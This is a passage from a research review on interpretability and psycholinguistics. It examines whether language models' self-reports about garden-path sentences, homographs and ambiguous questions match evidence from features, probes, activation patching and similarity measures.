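| Pythia-70m | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The values of 0.20, 0.23 and 0.07 mean that most of the preference came from features outside the selection. The 3.48 is also poor because the selected features produced a preference more than three times as large as the model's own. Hanna and Mueller think they missed many features that reduce the preference. For a value close to 1, they would have needed many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma 2, too many to label by hand.

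The steering results still show that the labelled features can change the preferred reading. But a measure of competition built only from these features would leave out most of what determines the model's preference. A self-report that disagreed with the measure might be wrong, or it might reflect features that nobody had labelled.

### How the choice of tool and layer matters

The kind of feature matters as well as the number of features. A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token separately, although much of what a model represents at one word carries over from earlier words. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) split Gemma 2's activations into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder that is new at the current token. They tested this split on sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "the old" is the subject and "man" is a verb meaning "operate".

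Standard features grouped the words of this sentence according to the misleading reading, while the predictable part linked "man" to "the boat", as the correct reading requires. Lubana and colleagues then compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous ones like "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between subject, verb and object were almost the same in both sets for the predictable part, but differed greatly for standard features. The researchers concluded that the predictable part captures the correct structure.

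The predictable part might also look the same in both sets because it is insensitive to the ambiguity. In addition, the model computes its activations at "man" before it reaches "the boat", so those activations cannot reflect which reading is correct. Lubana and colleagues did not steer the model on these sentences, which could have helped to decide between the explanations. Until someone does, a researcher who used standard features might conclude that the model had stayed with the misleading reading, while one who used the predictable part might conclude the opposite. The same self-report would then count as accurate for one researcher and inaccurate for the other.

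Results can also depend on the layer. *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) measured how much activations at the disambiguating word differed between 100 garden-path sentences and their unambiguous versions. Excluding the initial word representations, the difference peaked on average around layer 5 in GPT-2 and layer 17 in the larger GPT-2-medium. In masked models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap, it peaked at about layer 1.

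Baitalik and Datta also found that NP/Z sentences raised surprisal at the disambiguating word by an average of 6.18 in the two GPT-2 models, compared with 2.51 on a similar measure in the masked models. The two measures use different scales, but a smaller effect is plausible in a model whose input already includes the end of the sentence. Masked models are therefore less suitable for studying how a reader is misled and then corrected. The differences between layers show only where the two sentences diverge inside a model, which may not be where the model represents their structure.

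### Questions about the finished sentence

The measurements so far concern what a model represents while it reads, whereas a self-report comes later, when the model answers a question about what it has read. Hanna and Mueller tested a related case by asking models comprehension questions about complete garden-path sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, they asked "Did the boy smile?" (yes) and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no).

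Pythia gave the same answer whatever the question, so it scored 50 per cent. Gemma 2 answered 83 per cent of the NP/S questions and 71 per cent of the NP/Z questions correctly. Hanna and Mueller looked for the features behind Gemma 2's answers to find out whether it reused the structural features it had computed while reading, which they call repair, or worked out the structure again, which they call reanalysis.

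It seemed to do neither. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features that influenced both the preferred continuation and the answers by the number that influenced either. The overlap was 0 per cent for NP/S and 0.2 per cent for NP/Z. The features that most influenced the answers were not about sentence structure. Many promoted "yes" or "no", and some of those that promoted "yes" were most active on expressions of agreement such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

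Removing structural features also had little effect. When Hanna and Mueller switched off the NP/Z features that most favoured the garden-path reading, accuracy on NP/Z questions rose from 70.9 to 72.9 per cent, or one more correct answer out of 48. Switching off those that favoured the correct reading did not change accuracy. The low recovery values for Gemma 2 mean that the two lists of features are incomplete, so they may overlap less than complete lists would.

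This result is a reason for caution when asking a model about its earlier state. Gemma 2 computed a structure for the sentence but barely used it to answer a question about that sentence. If a model answered "Did you first take the chicken as the object?" in the same way, its answer would not be grounded in its earlier state, even if it happened to be right.

But the result doesn't show that models cannot give grounded reports, because answering a comprehension question doesn't require one. If the model was misled at first, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is still no, but the correct answer to "Did you first take the chicken as the object?" is yes. The model needs some record of its earlier reading to answer the question about itself, but it can ignore that reading when answering the comprehension question, and may even do better if it does.

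### What comprehension errors measure

A wrong answer to a comprehension question can have causes other than the survival of the first reading. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave the same questions to people and many different models. Each garden-path sentence had a counterpart with its clauses in the opposite order, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", whose structure is not misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?"

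| Garden-path sentence | People | People, clauses reordered | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Gemma 2, clauses reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13 | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods. | 48 | 56 | 36 | 55 |
| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly. | 30 | 64 | 20 | 46 |

People gave the "wrong" answer to sentences like the one about the deer about 80 per cent of the time even when the clauses were reordered, so most of these errors cannot come from a misleading structure. This supports the earlier suspicion that people are making a reasonable guess. Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as correct, although they point out that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". Sentences with "washed" are better for detecting a persistent misreading because "washed", like "dressed", refers to the boy himself when it has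 no object. Reordering the clauses in these sentences more than doubled Gemma 2's accuracy.

The low figures from Amouyal and colleagues do not contradict Gemma 2's 71 per cent in Hanna and Mueller's experiment. Amouyal and colleagues used a larger version of the model, and their figures cover only the questions that target the misreading. In Hanna and Mueller's experiment, the correct answer to half of the questions was "yes", so a model could score 71 per cent by getting all of those right and only 42 per cent of the others.

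Two other tasks produced similar errors, so the misreading is not just a habit of answering "yes". When models split a sentence into two simple ones, they made the deer the object of "hunted" more often for the garden-path version than for the reordered one. Models that gave a higher probability to the correct answer for a sentence were also more likely to split it correctly. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the boy washing the dog when given the garden-path sentence, but not when given the reordered one.

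More capable models also made errors. The best model that Amouyal and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78 per cent accuracy. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), GPT-5 answered 46.8 per cent of questions about garden-path structures correctly, and 93.7 per cent of those about other difficult structures. The two experiments used different material, so GPT-5's lower score does not mean that models got worse.

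Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, had models finish sentences instead of answering questions about them. One of their 30 fragments was "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" looks like what the householder said. The second "that" shows that this phrase describes the builder, whom the householder had arranged to pay, and "the bill" has to begin a new clause, as in "the bill was fair". In five families of models from before 2024, larger models were less likely to continue the fragment grammatically. Some completions treated the bill as the thing to be paid, as if the second "that" were not there.

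In a follow-up experiment, Cao and Schuler shortened the fragment to "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical ending. Larger models tended to continue as if the extra "that" were a typing error, while smaller ones tended to ignore the beginning and start a new clause. So larger models may have kept their first reading because they gave more weight to the earlier words and treated the disambiguating word as a mistake. If so, a larger model that said it still held its first reading would be reporting accurately.

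### Traces of the first reading in later text

If a model's answers make little use of its earlier reading, that reading might have no further influence. Ding tested this in 24 models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. This is the closest anyone has come to following up Hanna and Mueller's work in larger models. Ding used structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure that has just occurred. A model read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the start of an unrelated sentence, "While the nurse washed". Ding then compared the probability of "the baby", which makes the baby the object of "washed", with the probability of ", the baby", which begins a new clause.

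A garden-path sentence differs from ordinary text in other ways too, and its missing comma could teach the model that this writer omits commas. Ding therefore used four versions of the first sentence and calculated:

trace = (hunted − slept) − (hunted with comma − slept with comma)

Each term is the model's preference for making the baby an object after reading that version. "Slept" cannot take an object, so the subtraction removes anything that the missing comma or the choice of verb would cause on its own. The trace was positive in all 22 models in the main experiment, and on average it roughly doubled the odds that the model would make the baby an object. It was about three quarters as large as the effect of "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer really is the object.

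Further controls ruled out most simpler explanations. Replacing "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object, produced a smaller effect, so the missing comma was not the main cause. The passive "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" still contains "hunted the deer" but doesn't allow the deer to be an object. With this sentence, only 12 per cent of the trace remained in a typical model, but 45 per cent remained in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Part of the trace in that model may come from those three words and not from the structure of the whole sentence.

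Ding then used activation patching to find where the trace was stored. Replacing the activations at "the deer" removed almost all of the trace in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The models had computed these activations before "ran" ruled out the object reading. The activations from "ran" onwards encoded the corrected structure and separately reduced the models' surprisal at a later garden-path sentence. The models therefore keep information about both the first reading and the correction, at different positions in the text.

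In all 22 models, the trace was larger when the model had more strongly expected an object after the verb. A model that could draw on this information would have a basis for saying both that it had favoured the object reading and how strongly.

Ding's results are compatible with those from Gemma 2, because a model's first reading can affect how it continues a text without affecting how it answers a comprehension question. Neither experiment included a question about how the model had first read "the deer" or "the chicken". Researchers could test whether a model's answer to such a question is grounded by patching the activations at the noun, as Ding did, and checking whether the answer changes.

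## Homographs: competing meanings inside a model, and the model's own ratings of them

Studies of single words have come closer to comparing what a model states with what happens inside it. In *Lost in Disambiguation*, Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024) had three models rate how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences, then compared the ratings with the similarity of each model's activations at that word. The ratings were almost unrelated to the activation similarity. Later work on homographs gives reasons to suspect that activation similarity was a poor measure, though the models' ratings may instead have had little to do with their internal states.

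### Ratings against activations

The sentences came from *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021). Each is short and brings out one sense of a word. For example, the newspaper is an organisation in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and an object in "The newspaper got wet from the rain". People used a slider to rate how similar the word's meaning was in each pair of sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with the same sense of a polyseme averaged 0.89, pairs with different but related senses 0.73, and pairs of homonyms 0.17.

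Capone and colleagues used 236 sentence pairs and chat versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to copy out both sentences, write a short motivation and then give a rating from 1 to 100. They took the activations at the word in each copied sentence and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table uses activations from the last layer and shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the measures are unrelated.

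| Model | Model's ratings and human ratings | Cosine similarity and human ratings | Model's ratings and cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.404 | −0.020 | 0.042 |
| Gemma | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.118 |

None of the correlations in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero, although Scott and colleagues later described them as weak. With 236 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be distinguishable from zero. Averaging the activations over the last four layers gave similar correlations, between −0.002 and 0.066.

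The middle column suggests that the problem lies with cosine similarity. The models' ratings followed human judgements moderately well, so the models must have had information about the meanings that cosine similarity did not pick up. A measure that misses differences in meaning the model can use is poor evidence that the model's statements are wrong.

The ratings are also not quite self-reports, because the prompt asked about the use of a word in two sentences, and a model can answer that from its extensive knowledge of English. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the right dictionary definition as well as systems built for the task. When models explained a word's meaning in their own words, up to 98 per cent of their explanations were correct.

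In early trials, Capone and colleagues asked for the rating before the explanation. The models tended to give every pair the same rating, and the ratings often did not fit the explanations that followed. The ratings improved when the explanation came first, but a model could then base its rating on what it had just written, as any reader could. A rating reached this way would not meet Lindsey's requirement of internality.

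### The word comes before its context

The word's position may be part of the problem. In "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", the context that clarifies the meaning of "newspaper" comes after it, so it cannot affect a left-to-right model's activations at that word. Haber and Poesio excluded GPT-2 from their analysis for this reason.

The copied sentences were a way around this, because a model that is copying has already read the whole original and can look back at it. But the last layers at any word prepare the prediction of the next word, which is already settled in a copy. The activations at "newspaper" may therefore mostly reflect whether "fired" or "was" comes next. "The newspaper was sued for defamation" and "The newspaper wasn't very interesting" have nearly the same next word but use different senses of "newspaper", while "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" uses the same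 sense as the first sentence but has a different next word. Capone and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the near-zero correlations with human ratings.

Results from masked models, which do not have to predict the next word, fit it too. In Haber and Poesio's experiment, cosine similarity in the late layers of BERT Large correlated with human ratings at 0.687. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024) compared the layers of BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. Cosine distance explained the most variation in human ratings at layer 12 (36 per cent), though layer 7 was close behind (35 per cent). Late layers therefore seem to be a poor place to look for word meaning only in some kinds of model.

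### Two meanings, layer by layer

Scott and colleagues followed ambiguous words through every layer of three left-to-right models: GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each model, they used 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms and 86 to 94 pairs with words that have gained a related sense, such as "mouse". In one sentence a cat chases a mouse across the kitchen floor, and in the other somebody replaces the batteries in a wireless mouse.

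They compared the activations at the word in the two sentences by cosine distance:

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists of activations, *a* · *b* is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths as vectors. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

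They also compared what the model would predict after the word, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = Σ *P*(word) × log [*P*(word) / *Q*(word)]

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities of the next word in the two sentences, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula has the same form as Zhou and colleagues' belief update, but uses words instead of structures. Suppose only two next words are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in one sentence and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. The divergence is then about 1.4, using natural logarithms. It is zero if the probabilities are the same in both sentences.

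Scott and colleagues also got next-word probabilities from earlier layers by using the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to those layers' activations. The table gives the results for homonyms as averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. KL divergence was sometimes infinite in the late layers of the larger models, so the table shows ranks from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) for those models.

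| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Cosine distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 2.1 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cosine distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Cosine distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

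In all three models, the activations for the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. Words with related senses showed the same pattern. The fall in cosine distance is more surprising than the steady rise in KL divergence, which is partly expected because early activations are not yet in a form that the final step can decode well.

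Activations can become more alike in direction without losing what distinguishes them. For example, the lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine distance of 0.4. If both gain a third entry of 10, the distance falls to 0.04, although the first two entries differ as much as before. A final step that relies on those two entries will still produce very different predictions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports a similar effect in real language models, where a small number of entries dominate cosine similarity.

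Capone and colleagues had considered a related problem, that all of a model's activations might point in roughly the same direction. They measured the similarity of 1,000 random pairs of tokens in each model. In the last layer, it averaged 0.75 in Gemma, so even unrelated words had similar activations, but only 0.14 in Mistral and 0.23 in Llama. Mistral's and Llama's ratings were no more clearly related to cosine similarity than Gemma's, so a shared direction cannot be the whole explanation. A few large entries that vary from word to word could still outweigh the rest without raising the average similarity.

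Scott and colleagues propose that their results explain the mismatch that Capone and colleagues found. If differences in meaning affect a model's predictions while its late activations move closer together, its ratings can reflect a difference that late cosine similarity largely misses. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has repeated the rating experiment with activations from the middle layers. The last layers also differ from one another, and in Qwen, cosine distance rose again in the final layer, to 0.50.

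The two measures also gave different results when Scott and colleagues set the activations of a single layer to zero. In Llama, this reduced the cosine distance in later layers by at most about 14 per cent on average, but removed 95 to 100 per cent of the KL divergence. A researcher using only cosine distance would have concluded that the model still separated the meanings, although its predictions no longer did. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of both. How well a measure or layer works may therefore depend on the model.

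### Whether the late activations still matter

To test whether the late activations still carry the distinction, Scott and colleagues used activation patching on 66 to 86 pairs of homonyms per model, such as "The fresh air smells very clean" and "The classical air plays beautifully". They replaced the activations at the homonym in one sentence with those from the other, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most likely next words then matched those for the other sentence.

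For homonyms, the match was 23 to 34 per cent when early layers were patched, 66 to 79 per cent for middle layers and 95 to 97 per cent for late layers. The late activations thus determine the output, even though the two meanings look more alike in those layers when measured by cosine distance.

The result for the late layers is unsurprising, because the prediction after "air" depends only on the last layer's activations at "air", and replacing those has to replace the prediction. The result for the middle layers is more informative. After a patch there, later layers can still use the other words of the original sentence, yet most of the likely next words came from the new sentence. Most of the relevant information had therefore reached the ambiguous word by the middle of the network.

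Patching also moves everything else in the activations, including grammar. In many of the pairs, the word is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, as in "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight". A model can predict different next words after "book" just because different words tend to follow nouns and verbs.

Scott and colleagues controlled for grammatical role by comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where its position and role change but its meaning does not. In Llama's middle layers, the median cosine distance was 0.22 for such pairs and 0.55 for homonyms. But "cat" is a noun in both sentences, so the control does not show how much of the distance between homonyms comes from the difference between nouns and verbs.

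### Better-matched sentences

*RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) avoids this problem by keeping the part of speech constant. It has four sentences for each of 112 words, usually differing in a single word: "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". In these examples the deciding word also comes before "bat", so a left-to-right model can use it when it reaches that word. People rated the 672 sentence pairs, six per word, from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning".

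A single participant's ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with those of the other participants. Cosine distance in BERT had a correlation of −0.58 with the human ratings, negative because a larger distance should go with less related meanings. Trott and Bergen also found that cosine distance systematically made two uses of the same sense seem less related than people considered them, and two homonyms seem more related. Two facts, whether the senses were the same and whether the word was a homonym or a polyseme, explained 66 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, while cosine distance from two models combined explained 37 per cent.

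Researchers can use such ratings to choose where in a model to measure. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) calculates the cosine distance between two uses of a word at every layer of the Pythia models, then selects the layer where that distance best predicts how related people judge the uses to be. Checking their measure against human ratings in this way would have given Capone and colleagues reason to reject it before they compared it with the models' own ratings.

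But the models' ratings also follow human ratings, so a layer chosen to agree with people will probably agree with the models' ratings too. The layer and the ratings could agree just because both reflect the same facts about English, even if the activations didn't cause the ratings. It would be safer to choose the layer by another criterion, such as how strongly its activations affect the model's predictions, and then check whether it agrees with the ratings.

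### Settled meanings and live competition

Scott and colleagues kept a pair of sentences only if the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two was above 0.5, or above 1.0 for the patching experiment. For patching, the two sentences also had to share fewer than 40 per cent of their most likely next words. Because the model's final predictions had to differ for a pair to be included, the results describe how models separate two meanings when they do, but not how often they fail to.

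A more serious limit for studying competition between meanings is that most of the sentences make the meaning clear. After "wireless", hardly anything suggests that "mouse" means an animal. The distance between "mouse" in a sentence clearly about the device and "mouse" in one clearly about the animal shows how differently the model treats the two meanings. It doesn't show how much weight the model gives each meaning in "She saw the mouse", where both are possible, and a report of uncertainty would be about those weights.

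In a few pairs, the deciding word comes after the homograph. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to "pen", so a left-to-right model has the same activations and predictions at that word. Yet this pair passed the check for different predictions in all three models, so the check must have compared the sentences at a later point. If the average cosine distances include such pairs, they understate how far the models separate the meanings after reading the deciding word. "I need a pen" is still useful for testing competition between meanings, because it leaves the meaning open.

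### Invented homographs and neutral sentences

Researchers have to estimate how common each meaning of an ordinary homograph was in a model's training text. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, made their own homographs so that they would know these frequencies. They took pairs of unrelated words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word. For example, "marmalade" and "structure" both became "structalade". They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the altered texts, either cooking recipes or simple children's stories.

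To test meaning, Regneri and colleagues trained models on texts in which each of 50 made-up words replaced half the occurrences of two original words. The models could therefore learn "marmalade" and "structure" alongside the ambiguous "structalade". In the recipes, "marmalade" occurred 6,673 times and "structure" 334 times, so "structalade" was about 20 times as likely to mean marmalade as structure. The two meanings of "brealthy", which replaced "breath" and "wealthy" in the stories, were almost evenly balanced, at 21,775 to 21,283. Regneri and colleagues know these frequencies exactly but did not vary them step by step for the same word.

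They compared the activations at the end of three kinds of sentence:

| Sentence | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| This is another structalade, like the other one. | Neutral | Leaves the meaning open |
| This is another structalade, like the other marmalade. | Settled | Points to one meaning |
| This is another marmalade, like the other one. | Reference | Shows what that meaning looks like inside the model |

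There are corresponding settled and reference sentences for "structure". The researchers then calculated how far the deciding word moved the activations towards the reference:

shift = ½ × {[cos(*s*₁, *r*₁) − cos(*n*, *r*₁)] + [cos(*s*₂, *r*₂) − cos(*n*, *r*₂)]}

Here cos is cosine similarity, *n* is the neutral sentence, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the settled sentences for the two meanings, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the references. In an invented example, adding "marmalade" raises the similarity to the marmalade reference from 0.70 to 0.80, and adding "structure" raises the similarity to the structure reference from 0.60 to 0.74. The shift is the average of the two increases, 0.10 and 0.14, which is 0.12.

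The activations shifted towards the right meaning, mainly in the middle layers, where Scott and colleagues had found the greatest separation in much larger models. The settled sentence contains the word "marmalade", which could make it resemble the reference however the model interpreted "structalade". A comparison with invented general terms provides evidence against this. "Papango" replaced both "mango" and "papaya", and adding one of these fruits to the sentence produced no shift. But as Regneri and colleagues acknowledge, mango and papaya are so similar that "papango" may already have been close to both references, which would leave little room for a shift.

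The neutral sentences add a way of measuring which meaning the model favours before anything settles the matter:

lean = cos(*n*, *r*₁) − cos(*n*, *r*₂)

In the invented example, the neutral sentence has a similarity of 0.70 to the marmalade reference and 0.60 to the structure reference, so the model leans towards marmalade by 0.10. Regneri and colleagues found that their models generally leaned towards the more frequent meaning. Researchers can therefore use neutral sentences to compare balanced and biased homographs in a model, much as they do with human readers, taking the frequencies from the model's own training text.

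However, some of the lean may come from grammar. "This is another" needs a noun after it, which favours "breath" over "wealthy" even though "brealthy" stood for each about equally often. Pairs of nouns, such as "marmalade" and "structure", avoid this problem. A lean of zero is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the activations contain both meanings equally or neither of them. Measuring each meaning separately could distinguish these cases, much as Hanna and Mueller found separate features for the two structures of a garden-path sentence.

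Invented homographs are also useful for testing self-reports because no dictionary or textbook mentions a word like "structalade". A model that said it was unsure what the word meant in a neutral sentence could not be repeating a dictionary or textbook, though it could still be drawing on general knowledge of how often it had seen each use. The models that Regneri and colleagues trained are too small and specialised to answer questions about themselves, so this test would require adding invented words to the training of a more capable model. Small models are enough for measuring the lean alone. Each took no more than 40 minutes to train on one graphics processor, so researchers could train a series in which the ratio between the same word's two meanings falls from 20:1 to 1:1, and check whether the lean shrinks with it.

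## Asking models whether a text is ambiguous

Researchers who question chat models about ambiguity most often ask whether a text is ambiguous. Many models answer badly, even when a probe can apparently find the right answer in their activations. The evidence that these models detect ambiguity without reporting it is weaker than it looks.

### Yes-or-no questions

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) started from 40 ambiguous sentences or sentence pairs, such as "We saw her duck" and "The man saw the woman with the telescope". They changed the word order or a single word to produce a set of 1,529 sentences, 671 of which they counted as ambiguous. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the sentence ambiguous, since either the man or the woman may have the binoculars. The researchers count the version with "book" as unambiguous because people do not see with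 books.

They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous, using eight versions of the prompt. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Ambiguous structure | Ambiguous word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 44 | 49 |
| Mistral | 36 | 41 |
| Llama 3 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemma | 53 | 27 |

Under the researchers' rule, 556 of the 1,097 sentences in the structural set are ambiguous, so a model that always said yes would score 51 per cent. Gemma scored almost exactly that. Karamolegkou and colleagues suspect that most of the models are biased towards yes, but bias alone cannot explain the other three scores in that column, which are lower, because any model that ignored the sentence would get about half of the answers right. These models must have said yes more often to the unambiguous sentences than to the ambiguous ones, unless some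 of their answers were neither yes nor no.

The definition of "ambiguous" also matters. "The man saw the woman with the book" has the same two possible structures as the sentence with the telescope, and only knowledge about books rules one of them out. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge this and label sentences by plausibility. A model that judged by structure alone would call every sentence in the set ambiguous, and they would mark half of its answers wrong.

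Models did little better in Chinese. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested 12 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 5,712 phrases and sentences, 2,414 of them ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 43 to 63 per cent. Calling every item unambiguous would have scored 58 per cent, and only two models beat that. When the models reasoned step by step first, most gave a more even mix of yes and no answers, but their overall accuracy fell.

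Qwen3-32B's written reasoning helps explain its errors. Sometimes it missed the second reading, and sometimes it mistook something else for ambiguity, such as a missing subject. In other cases it found both readings and then dismissed one, so a "no" did not always mean that it had missed the second reading. For example, one Chinese phrase can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". The model described both meanings, judged the first more likely and answered no.

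Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, recorded the probability that a model gave to "yes" and calculated how often it was higher for an ambiguous question than for an unambiguous one. A general preference for yes or no cannot distort this score. On two sets of text questions, models with 4 to 27 billion parameters scored only 50 to 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These questions were ambiguous because they left something out, as in "When did the team win the championship?", so the result may not apply to sentences with two structures.

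### What the probes may have learned

Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained probes to tell ambiguous from unambiguous sentences. From about layer 5 onwards, probes on the activations at the last noun or the full stop were right at least 90 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the models seem to contain information about ambiguity but fail to use it effectively in their answers.

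However, the models' figures come from questions about variants of many sentences, while the probes' figures come from only 142 variants of the sentence with the telescope. On those variants, a probe can do well by separating telescopes and binoculars from books and dresses. It would then have learned which nouns are instruments for seeing, and it could learn that from any model that represents the meanings of nouns.

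Changing the verb could test whether a probe trained on sentences with "saw" has learned to recognise ambiguity or just optical instruments. "The man saw the woman with the book" has one plausible reading, but "The man hit the woman with the book" is ambiguous, because people can hit with books. Only a probe that has learned to recognise ambiguity should classify the two sentences differently.

Probes on the first noun and the verb reached 60 to 70 per cent accuracy, although a left-to-right model has not processed the last noun at that point. That much accuracy must come from the earlier words or from an uneven mix of labels. Each probe also learned from about 114 labelled examples what the researchers counted as ambiguous, whereas the models were given only the word "ambiguous". Some of the gap between the probes and the models may therefore come from the probes having learned the labelling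 rule, rather than from knowledge that the models failed to express.

The models also struggled to explain the possible readings. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked them to do this for 120 sentences, and only Qwen and Llama gave accurate readings, and only for the original sentences and those with synonyms. In some cases a model repeated its explanation of the original sentence when given a version with a synonym, which suggests that it had memorised a well-known example.

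### A few influential neurons

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, used more varied material and also changed the models' activations. They paired questions that leave out a detail, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", with versions that include it, in this case "in Russia". They averaged each model's activations over all the prompt's tokens and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of question apart. The probe was right on 91 to 97 per cent of new questions.

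Most of this accuracy depended on very few neurons, which here means single entries in the list of activations. The researchers identified them by adding random noise to the entries with the largest weights in the probe and checking how far accuracy fell. They found one neuron in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes given only these neurons did nearly as well as probes given the full list.

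Zhang and colleagues then steered the neurons on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had previously answered directly. The table shows how often the steered model declined to answer or asked for clarification.

| Model | Neurons steered | Declined or asked (%) | Declined or asked after steering all entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18 | 69 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13 | 54 |

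Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 18 to 56 per cent of comparable questions they had previously declined. The neurons therefore influence whether a model answers, but they need not represent ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues found the steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined with clear questions, so the direction may reflect declining as much as ambiguity.

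The probe's success could also come from the length of the questions. The clear version usually has more words, and averaging over tokens can turn length into a strong signal. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations are roughly a thousand or more times larger than the typical one and hardly change with the input. In Mistral 7B, they occur in entry 2070, which is also the one neuron that Zhang and colleagues identified in that model. According to Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, a special token that marks the start of the text always has such an activation when it comes first. If this token contributes a fixed value *M* and the other tokens contribute little, the average over *T* tokens is:

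average ≈ *M* / *T*

If *M* were 300, a 10-token question would have an average of 30 and a 15-token question would have an average of 20. A probe could separate these questions without any information about ambiguity. Llama 3.1 8B may have the same problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but only 3 per cent when they left out the first token.

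Zhang and colleagues checked their neurons on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them unambiguous, and the probes classified at least 89 per cent as clear. But trivia questions tend to be long, so a probe that measured length might also pass this check. The length explanation is only an inference from separate papers. Researchers could test it by leaving the first token out of the average or by matching the questions for length.

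### Recognising ambiguity without raising it

Models rarely mention ambiguity unless someone asks about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, typically 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

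Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to report ambiguity they have detected because training rewards direct answers. But most of the models also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous, so their recognition rates overstate how well they distinguish the two kinds of question. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, classifying about 90 per cent of the unambiguous questions correctly but at most 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

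The explanation also assumes that the models detect the ambiguity while answering. Asking a model to judge a question may itself lead it to look for other interpretations. Gemma 2 made little use of its earlier structural features when answering comprehension questions, so a model's analysis may differ between tasks. To show that a model hides an ambiguity it has detected, researchers would have to measure competition between the interpretations while the model answers.

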